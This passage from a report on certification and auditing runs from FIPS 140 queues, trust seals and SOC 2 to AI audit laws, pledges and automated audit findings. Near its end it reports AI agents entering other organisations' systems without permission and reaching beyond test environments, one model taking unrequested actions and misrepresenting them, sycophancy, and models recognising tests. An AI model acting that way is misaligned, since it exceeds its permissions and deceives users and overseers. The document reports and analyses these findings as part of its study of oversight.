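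NIST automated the step of certification that has clear right answers. Its server sends a cryptographic module a set of inputs, the module encrypts or signs them, and the server compares the results with the correct ones. Laboratories have had to use this system since mid-2020. A laboratory then checks how the whole module stores keys, handles errors and resists tampering, and writes a report for NIST's reviewers. According to CyberScoop, the reviewers have had to read hundreds of pages of documents, some in unsearchable files.

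Fast algorithm tests did little to shorten this second stage. CyberScoop reports that 30 recent validations took 348 days on average. *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026), from sec-certs, a project that archives certification records, shows that one Amazon module spent 377 days on NIST's public list. The module waited 329 days for review, the review took 25 days, and the laboratory and reviewers took another 23 days to settle comments.

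NIST (2026) acknowledges that it has struggled to keep up with the number of modules to review and with faster software releases. It started accepting modules under its newest standard in 2022, but had validated only 19 by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST then offered interim certificates, which were based on less rigorous reviews and valid for two years instead of the usual five.

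Two testing laboratories disagreed about how well interim validation had worked. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) described the queue as much improved. Lawlor (2025), of Lightship Security, told a conference that interim validation had not significantly shortened waiting times. He estimated that about 15 people were doing all the reviews, and expected NIST to narrow its reviews of some simpler modules. The interim certificates gave agencies more certified products but less assurance about each one.

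The queue has since shortened. NIST's list had 295 modules on 28 June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). Less than four weeks later, sec-certs counted 244. By 24 November the list had 182 modules, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) gives the status of 174 of them.

| Stage | Modules | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of fees | 2 | Laboratory and NIST |
| Corrections after a first, targeted check | 15 | Laboratory |
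| Waiting for the full review | 12 | NIST |
| Under review | 72 | NIST |
| Answering reviewers' comments | 50 | Laboratory |
| Reviewers considering the answers | 20 | NIST |
| Final checks | 3 | Both |

Few modules were waiting for a review to start, although one had been waiting since August 2025. More than a third were with the laboratories, so extra government reviewers alone would not clear the list. One of the modules belongs to SafeLogic. According to *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026), the module's algorithms had already passed the automatic tests when it joined the queue on 19 May. Six months later, reviewers were still considering the laboratory's answers to their comments.

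It is unclear why the list shrank. NIST may have reviewed modules faster, checked some of them less fully or received fewer applications. Vendors can also choose not to be listed. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the agency had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months despite losing staff.

NIST now wants to automate more of the review and eventually finish it in days. atsec's *Embracing ACMVP at a Crossroads* describes a trial system that takes a module's features and lists the evidence its laboratory must supply, leaving out questions that don't apply. The laboratory can upload and correct the evidence piece by piece. This should spare reviewers irrelevant paperwork, but they still have to judge whether the evidence is convincing.

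In an early NIST survey, testing laboratories found security flaws in almost half the modules they tested and in about a quarter of the algorithm implementations. But automatic algorithm tests can only check whether a product follows the standard, and the standard itself may be unsafe. Many validated products included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST withdrew in 2014 after press reports suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. Slow reviews can also harm security. A certificate covers a particular version, so a vendor that repairs a flaw may need a new validation before its federal customers can use the repaired version as a validated product.

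### Privacy seals for untrustworthy websites

In the late 1990s, websites began to display seals from organisations that vouched for how the sites handled visitors' data. The best known was TRUSTe. Sites wanted a seal because it reassured customers. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, supported certification as an alternative to detailed regulation.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether websites with trust seals were more trustworthy than those without. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that checked websites automatically. One of its systems gave each online form a different email address and counted the messages each address received. Another installed each program it found on its own virtual computer and looked for spyware. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, compared about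 half a million popular sites.

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal. The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail an automatic test.

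Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites have the most to gain from looking respectable, so they will apply in large numbers if a certifier checks little. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own descriptions of their practices. At first it required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards led it to require a change at a certified site. It also earned fees only from the sites it approved.

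Edelman argues that, for years, the good reputation of the first certified sites kept visitors from learning to ignore the seal. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements. By January 2006, the untrustworthy share had risen to 3.4% of 1,554 certified sites. This comparison is rough because it assumes that each site's behaviour never changed.

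TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, writing that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. If so, the seal may have improved some sites while still attracting bad ones. SiteAdvisor also tested for practices that TRUSTe's rules did not cover, such as sending hundreds of emails a week to people who had signed up. A site could therefore follow the rules and still count as untrustworthy, although many visitors would not have known how narrow the rules were.

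Later evidence supported the charge of weak checking. The FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013 (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014).

BBBOnLine, a competing seal programme, examined applicants more closely than TRUSTe did, and only 3 of the 287 sites with its seal were untrustworthy. These numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate linked the seal to less trustworthy sites. BBBOnLine's seal cost up to $7,000 a year and TRUSTe's up to $7,999, so a site owner could not have judged from the price how thorough each check was. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

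SiteAdvisor's cheap automatic tests revealed more about these websites than the certificates did. The same technology could have improved TRUSTe's checks, but the sites that paid its fees had little reason to ask for that. Similarly, AI developers could pay for automated audits that they can easily pass, while an independent group that sells them nothing uses the same tools to find the faults.

### How SOC 2 reports became cheaper

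A company that stores other businesses' data may have to answer hundreds of security questions from each customer. Since 2011, it has been able to give customers a SOC 2 report instead. In this report, an accounting firm judges whether the company's controls, such as limits on who can open customer files, are suitable. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, sets the standards for these reports.

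Collecting evidence for a SOC audit used to involve dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes software that connects to a client's systems, gathers the evidence automatically and shows it to the auditor on a live dashboard. An auditor can use the time saved to ask harder questions or to sign more reports.

Dozens of vendors now sell SOC 2 compliance software, and some promise results in weeks or even hours. Most are not accounting firms, so they can't sign a SOC 2 report. They refer their customers to auditors, often small firms, and some advertise thousands of reports a year. Many companies seek a report mainly because a customer contract requires one. A buyer that asks only whether a supplier has a report gives the supplier a reason to choose the quickest one.

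Auditors interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy complained of pressure on fees and of reports that differed only in the client's logo. These auditors compete with firms that work with vendors of SOC 2 tools, so they have an interest in defending more expensive work. The vendors say their tools make SOC 2 reporting more efficient and the reports easier for companies to obtain.

The referrals also create a conflict of interest. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one vendor could lose them all at once if it reports too many problems. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists other terms that can threaten an auditor's independence, including a fee or deadline set by the vendor and a ban on criticising the vendor. Some contracts require the auditor to pay the vendor for access to the evidence. An AI model auditor that relied on one company for both its testing agent and its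 clients would have a similar conflict of interest.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 a writer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that sold compliance software, of faking the evidence behind its customers' SOC 2 reports. The writer claims to work for a current or former customer and to have investigated with people at other customers. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company supplied made-up records of board meetings and security exercises, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and sent customers to audit firms that approved them without proper checks.

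The main evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of reports. According to the analysis summarised in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical standard wording, including the same grammatical errors. Reportedly, all 259 Type II reports had the same conclusion, with a word missing from the same sentence. DeepDelver also alleges that some conclusions were written before the end of the period they were supposed to cover.

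Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS, the company said that it does not issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for their conclusions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It described the allegedly fake evidence as standard templates. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve also blamed industry templates for the similarities between reports. It adds that several customers, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to competitors.

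Shared wording alone would not prove fraud, because auditors' opinions normally follow a standard form. Identical test results for companies with very different systems would be much harder to explain, as would conclusions written before the auditor saw the evidence. The allegation about when the conclusions were written is therefore more serious than the number of matching reports, and investigators with access to the original files could check it.

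According to DeepDelver's account of the sale, Delve first asked for $15,000, then $13,000. When the customer threatened to go elsewhere, Delve lowered the price to $6,000 and included a second certificate and a penetration test (a simulated attack). This account comes from one anonymous customer. If it is accurate, the discount reflected competition, since Delve's technology can't have become more efficient during the negotiation.

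The AICPA has not publicly judged the allegations. In a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page, it says it is looking into anonymous claims about a compliance vendor it does not name. It promises action against any members who broke professional standards and says it refers unlicensed auditors to state regulators.

The way accountants check one another's SOC 2 work has also changed. In peer review, an outside accountant examines a sample of a firm's audits. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timetable looks unreasonable or there are other warning signs, reviewers may compare about five reports, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A firm that gave every client the same examination would not meet the standards.

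Software has made comparing reports very cheap, and buyers or regulators could compare thousands at once if they had access to them. But SOC 2 reports usually go only to selected readers, so each customer tends to see just one report from a given auditor. Language models can also reword a template for every client, so varied wording will soon be little evidence that an auditor wrote each report separately.

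None of this shows whether SOC 2 has made companies more secure. A good examination can reveal gaps that a company didn't know about, and continuous monitoring can catch a control that stops working between audits. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare security breaches at similar companies with and without careful examinations, but companies rarely publish enough information about their breaches or their examinations.

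### Bugs that anyone can reproduce

Finding faults with little effort has produced clearer benefits when programmers could confirm the faults. In fuzzing, a tool feeds large numbers of unusual inputs to a program and watches for crashes. Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published the first well-known study in 1990. Random characters crashed or froze between a quarter and a third of the Unix programs they tested. They made their tools and results freely available, but when they repeated the work in 1995, many of the same faults were still there.

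In 2014, the Heartbleed bug in the OpenSSL encryption library exposed a large share of the world's secure websites. Two years later, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which made fuzzing part of routine maintenance for many open-source projects. The service is free for the projects and runs continuously. When an input causes a crash, the system reduces it to a small example and sends it privately to the maintainers, who can run it to reproduce the crash. After they change the code, the system runs the example again and closes the report if the crash is gone. Google normally publishes the bug after 90 days, which puts some pressure on maintainers to act.

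By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz had helped about 1,000 projects find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs. Common Criteria evaluations had led to a few hundred fixes by 2006, on the rough estimate above, though the evaluated products were very different and their fixes may have been more important. The number of fixes also doesn't show how many attacks they prevented. Still, the maintainers did change the software, which a certificate or test score can't guarantee.

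Fuzzing is good at finding crashes and errors in how a program uses memory, but it can miss a flaw that lets one customer read another's files without crashing anything. Someone also has to write a small program that connects the fuzzer to each part of the software. Google began using language models to write these programs in 2023, and a year later they had helped find 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades.

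### When reports outrun repairs

Language models also made it easy to write a bug report without finding a bug. The best-known example is curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had offered rewards for security flaws since 2019. In mid-2025 he estimated that, of that year's reports, about 20% were worthless AI-written text and only about 5% described a genuine vulnerability. Many of the rest looked plausible enough that volunteers had to investigate them. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

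Suppose a project receives 100 reports, five of them genuine, and three volunteers each spend an hour on every report. They spend 300 hours confirming five faults, or 60 hours per fault. If the project accepts only reports that include a runnable example of the fault, and this removes all 95 bad ones, the volunteers need just 15 hours in total. A tool that cuts the effort of writing a report to a tenth could help this project or overwhelm it, depending on whether the project requires proof.

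AI-assisted reports have been very useful to curl when the people submitting them checked them. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent Stenberg a list of possible faults found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. By spring 2026 Stenberg said he was getting fewer worthless reports, but so many good ones that he spent hours on them every day. Much of the wasted effort was gone, but the faults still had to be fixed. Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed software flaws suggests that the time people have to handle reports is also a limit on a larger scale.

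Automation can help with repairs too. In a US Defense Department contest that ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers planted in real software, and wrote working patches for 43. The organisers could check that each patch removed the flaw and that the software still worked. A maintainer also has to decide whether a patch is easy to maintain and suits the rest of the code, so repairing a flaw takes more work than writing the patch.

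AI auditors can copy part of this method. When they report deception, they can supply the full conversation, the exact model version and the settings so that the developer can rerun the test. A model may answer differently each time, so the report should also give the number of attempts. A fault that appears in 30 runs out of 100 is easy to confirm, but if it appears only once in 10,000, checking a repair may take thousands of runs.

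Repairing a model is also less precise than repairing a program. A programmer can often fix a crash by changing a few lines, then keep the failing input as a permanent test. A developer that retrains a model to stop one kind of deception may teach it to avoid the test question, or may change its behaviour elsewhere. The developer therefore has to test related situations and repeat older tests. Cheap auditing agents can do much of this testing, but the developer still needs researchers who can find the cause of a failure and managers willing to delay a release while they do.

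## Laws, contracts and pledges that call for AI audits

Illinois will require outside audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. Most other demands for audits are voluntary or still in draft. Auditors would mainly check whether a developer's safety controls work as described, and few of the demands require anyone to test a model. Incidents and politics explain these demands better than falling audit costs do.

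### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to also require an independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

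From 1 January 2028, each company must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's section on the framework. This section also requires the company to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and bans misleading statements about them. The audit need not cover the duties to report incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Levi and colleagues and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) both describe an audit of compliance with the whole act, which is more than the text requires.

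The auditor also doesn't have to test a model. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the act doesn't specify how frequent or thorough those assessments must be. An auditor could correctly report that a company had followed a weak framework. The Common Criteria had the same limitation when vendors wrote their own security claims.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the act doesn't define a financial interest, limit how long an auditor can serve, or expressly stop it from checking controls it helped to design. Even with a fixed fee, the auditor has a reason to please the developer, which decides whom to hire next year.

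The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, though the developer may make it read them on site and forbid it to take notes. This is broad access to documents, but the act doesn't expressly let the auditor query the model, which even an AAL-1 audit would allow. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy.

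A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Developers also have a reason to promise little, because the state can't penalize them for writing a modest framework. Publishing the frameworks limits this somewhat, since customers and critics can compare them.

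### California and Virginia: rules for the auditors

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge market rates, but the company they assess can't control their conclusions or tie their pay to the result.

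According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, an early version of the bill would have had courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to buy certificates and to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle the case.

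The definition of an audit also narrowed. The California Assembly's *SB 813* describes a version that included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final law covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A company could therefore comply in full and still have a dangerous model that no law forbids.

The second law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of this kind without registering. Its independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors can't check their own work or assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the company, had a major role in the audited work during the previous 12 months. They must also list any gaps in the evidence or access they received, which should make a superficial audit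 easier to recognise.

An earlier draft would have banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own professional standards, but the allegations about Delve show that such standards need to be enforced. For other auditors, the main sanction is removal from the registry if they don't correct the problem when given the chance.

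The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that checking the auditors under a July 2025 version of the bill would cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the state charge auditors enough to cover its costs. If 50 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which could keep small firms out of the market even if cheap tools had made it easier for them to enter.

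Virginia's HB 797 required a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent verifiers, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that supports such audits, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

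*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify. This is similar to how a large company checks its accounts, and it lets an auditor go to the committee if managers ignore a finding.

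The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who can be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but without those definitions, two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits.

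The companies have since agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the commitments, which the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

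The companies have no deadline for finishing an audit. They will also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have to agree on a price and scope before it knows what it will check. A developer could keep the December promise by signing a contract with an organisation it already works with, such as METR in Anthropic's case. A company that announced an audit but never had one might still face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue deceptive claims, as it did against TRUSTe.

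### Europe and Congress

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring an audit of the model itself. Companies that sign it agree to let qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, such as help with chemical weapons or loss of human control. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Developers that breach the Act can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

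The code lets a developer skip the outside tests if its model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic because few people can do the work. It also weakens the developer's reason to help train more of them, although the code tells developers without outside evaluators to allow for the extra uncertainty.

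*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, describes a growing number of proposals from US legislators, officials and companies. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Developers that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. Another bill, the VET AI Act, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators.

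A federal law could eventually replace parts of the state system. Illinois will let developers comply by following federal rules on incidents and catastrophic risk, if those rules also require an equivalent independent audit. That would spare companies a second audit without lowering the standard, much as the single audit does for medical-device factories.

### What customers and insurers ask for

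Business customers can demand an audit even if no law requires one. Many already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, but it covers little of how a supplier's AI behaves. The AICPA, the accountants' body, now works with AIUC, a start-up that combines certification with insurance for AI agents. Together they offer a SOC 2 examination paired with a certificate called AIUC-1. Desai reports that the certificate adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

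Frequent audits help only if each one is good enough. Suppose a serious fault appears at a random time, and each audit has a 60% chance of finding it. With yearly audits, the fault lasts 14 months on average before an auditor finds it. With quarterly audits, it lasts three and a half months. But if each quarterly audit has only a 15% chance of finding it, the fault lasts more than 18 months on average, longer than with the yearly audits.

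Insurers could charge less for agents that pass a demanding test and refuse to cover those that fail. But they can also exclude AI from their policies, which leaves them no reason to ask for an audit. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

If a contract requires only "a current AI audit report", the supplier can buy the cheapest one. Desai suggests that buyers ask who did the assessment, what expertise they have, and what the assessment covered and excluded. A buyer could also specify the model version and require a new test after a major update. Large customers can insist on such terms, but a small company using a standard online contract usually can't.

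### How the demands compare

| | Illinois | California | White House accord | EU code | AIUC-1 with SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training a frontier model, with revenue above $500 million | None; the laws regulate auditors | Signing the accord | Signing the code | The company's choice or a customer's request |
| Depth | Compliance with the framework and related duties; internal controls | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Whether safety controls work | Tests of the model for systemic risks | Security controls and tests of AI agents |
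| Frequency | Yearly from 2028 | No set frequency | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | New models, with exceptions | Agent tests every quarter |
| Access | All necessary documents, possibly only on site | No right of access, but auditors must report gaps | Not specified in the December commitments | Adequate access to the model | Depends on the contract |
| Who chooses and pays | Developer | Audited company | Developer | Developer | Company seeking the certificate |
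| Publication | Summary and redacted report | Report goes to the audited company | Reports go to a board committee | Public summary where needed; fuller report to EU officials | SOC 2 report goes to selected readers |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Auditor's removal from the registry | None | Fines for breaking the AI Act | Loss of the certificate or customers |

None of these arrangements routinely takes the choice of auditor away from the audited company, although taking it away was central to the reform that worked in Gujarat. They also don't require anyone to repeat a sample of audits to check the auditors' work. California's agency can investigate a complaint about an auditor, but an outsider who sees only a favourable report will rarely know enough to complain.

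### Did falling costs create the demand?

The timing suggests that cheap auditing tools did not prompt these laws. California legislators were already considering a register of AI auditors in July 2025, three months before Anthropic released Petri. Early versions of SB 813 would also have had private organisations certify models. Legislators may have known that testing would get cheaper, but the main public arguments were about trust and danger.

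Incidents are a more likely reason for these laws and pledges. The accord asks developers to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Mascellino notes that this wording followed disclosures by three of its signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported test models reaching beyond their test environments. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, linked California's laws to OpenAI's disclosures and to a growing reluctance to let companies assess themselves.

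The Transparency Coalition points out that state legislators were working on audits before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so incidents can't be the only reason for these measures. Concern about future risks had already led legislators to consider audits. CIO Dive reports that Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, argued for more oversight because of the risks that AI could pose to humanity. The incidents probably helped the bills pass and influenced the accord's wording.

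Politics affected the form of the demands for audits. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers, and itself chose a voluntary accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A promise to hire auditors let the administration respond to public concern without new regulation. It may also have suited the companies, if they expected something stricter otherwise.

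There is some indirect evidence that the cost of audits matters. Illinois exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from the audit, which suggests that legislators still considered it a burden. The act also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make their claims easier to verify. Quarterly testing under AIUC-1 would be hard to sell if every round needed weeks of manual work, so cheap tools probably helped there.

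For the companies that Illinois covers, however, the price of an audit probably matters little. If an audit cost $2 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of its revenue on it, and halving the price would save 0.2% of revenue. Cheaper auditing could matter more later, when legislators consider extending the duty to smaller developers or requiring audits several times a year. Anyone measuring the effect could look at those decisions.

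### If compliance becomes cheap, should there be more rules?

Companies often argue that a new rule would cost too much to follow. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, uses the term "compliance zero" for a future in which AI brings that cost close to nothing. An AI system could keep records, compare them with the law and draft reports, leaving people to deal with the exceptions. Governments could then require protections that now seem too expensive.

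The argument is strong for routine paperwork. Levi and colleagues note that developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours in Illinois and New York but 15 days in California, and that the states define a catastrophe differently. Software could work out which rules apply and prepare each report from the same records. Small developers would benefit most, since they can't spread the cost of a legal department over billions of dollars in sales.

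Ohm also warns that if software makes almost any rule cheap to follow, legislators have less reason to keep rules simple. Suppose software cuts the cost of following each rule by 90%, and legislators respond by writing ten times as many rules. Companies pay as much as before, and now nobody can read all the rules or easily tell which ones matter. A developer might then use software to determine what the law requires, and its auditor might use the same software to check the answer.

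*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, suggests that legislators could pass a rule now that takes effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with it. This would reduce the risk of burdening companies too early, and a government would not have to start writing the rule after the danger had become obvious. It would also reduce the advantage of large companies, which can afford compliance more easily than start-ups.

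O'Keefe and Frazier accept that regulation will still be costly after AI has automated many compliance tasks. In the earlier worked example, new tools cut the cost of an audit from 100 to 46, but 40 of the remaining cost was for work the tools could not make cheaper. A rule that took effect only when the whole audit cost less than 30 would therefore never take effect. If the rule counted only the tasks that AI can automate, it could take effect when the audit cost 46, because those tasks would account for only 6.

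Repairing a model or delaying its release can cost far more than auditing it. Automation may reduce the work of repair, but sales lost during a delay are a separate cost. A rule might be cheap to follow only because it has no effect on releases.

A price trigger also doesn't account for audit quality. The hypothetical Firm B offered its weak audit for the same $40,000 as Firm A's good one, so either could trigger the rule. The trigger would have to include a minimum detection rate, measured on models with planted faults that neither the developer nor the auditor had seen. An independent party would have to run that test, because companies that sell compliance software gain if the rule takes effect early, while developers gain if it takes effect late.

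Cheap compliance is therefore a good reason to require more logging, faster incident reports and repeated automated tests. It is a weaker reason to require more outside audits, because much of their cost comes from hiring scarce experts who take responsibility for the conclusion. A fixed starting date is also risky, as Europe's queues for medical-device certificates showed. But qualified people were scarce there too, and a trigger based only on automation would not have reflected that shortage.

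### Criticisms of loosely defined audit duties

The most common complaint is that governments are asking for audits before anyone has agreed on what makes a good one. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature. She argued that without objective standards, a registry would encourage audits of doubtful quality and lead to distrust. The Transparency Coalition's chief executive replied that the bill was a good first step, and compared it to the audits that give people confidence in company accounts.

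California partly answered Bennett's objection by ordering one agency to write criteria for expert verifiers a year before the registry opens. But those criteria apply only to the optional designation, so an auditor can register without meeting them. The auditor must still describe its methods and follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist. A customer could easily mistake a registration number for proof of skill, even though the state must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

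Waiting for complete standards would also have a drawback, because auditors learn partly by doing audits. But CDT notes that it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, so a government that fixed the tests today might force everyone to repeat outdated ones for years. The government could start with rules that don't depend on the science of evaluation, such as banning auditors from checking their own work or requiring them to disclose publicly what they could not see.

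A second criticism is that audits may examine the wrong things. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's law on hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Illinois law carries a similar risk because its audits mostly check whether a developer followed its own plan.

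Supporters of such limited audits can reply that it is useful to know when a developer has not followed its own plan, and that an auditor can determine this with more confidence than whether a model is safe. That argument is fair as long as the audit report makes its scope clear, but it fails if a regulator or customer treats the report as evidence that the model is safe and stops looking for other evidence.

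The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to consider the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. A developer that takes this advice too far might limit what its auditor writes down. Levi and colleagues suggest a private trial audit before the Illinois audit requirement takes effect, which would give a company time to fix faults but would also show it which questions to expect.

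Lawmakers could reduce this fear by giving developers credit for faults they find, report and repair quickly, while keeping full penalties for faults they hide. The credit would have to depend on the repair, not on having bought an audit. Otherwise it would repeat the problem with California's abandoned presumption, under which a certificate could have protected a developer in court even if the certifier had checked very little.

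## What audits of AI systems have found, missed and changed

Audits have found serious faults in AI models, and developers have repaired some of them. But a review of outside evaluations found that companies had publicly documented a specific response to only 14% of the significant risks reported. Anthropic now runs an auditing agent on every new model, and AI has also begun to do some of the repairs. Good audit results can still be misleading, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and developers can choose which scores to publish.

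### Automated audits before release

Anthropic has used Petri, the open-source auditing agent, to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Petri needs only paid access to a model, so researchers can compare rival companies' models without asking permission. In a comparison that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them.

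Newer models generally behaved better than older ones. Developers may have found and fixed faults, but the scores would also improve if they had trained models on situations like Petri's or if newer models recognised more of the tests.

Less is public about auditing agents at other developers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic, which used an auditing agent for part of the work, found some sycophancy in nearly all the models from both companies. OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic, but the exchange may not have caused the improvement, because OpenAI was already developing GPT-5 at the time. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

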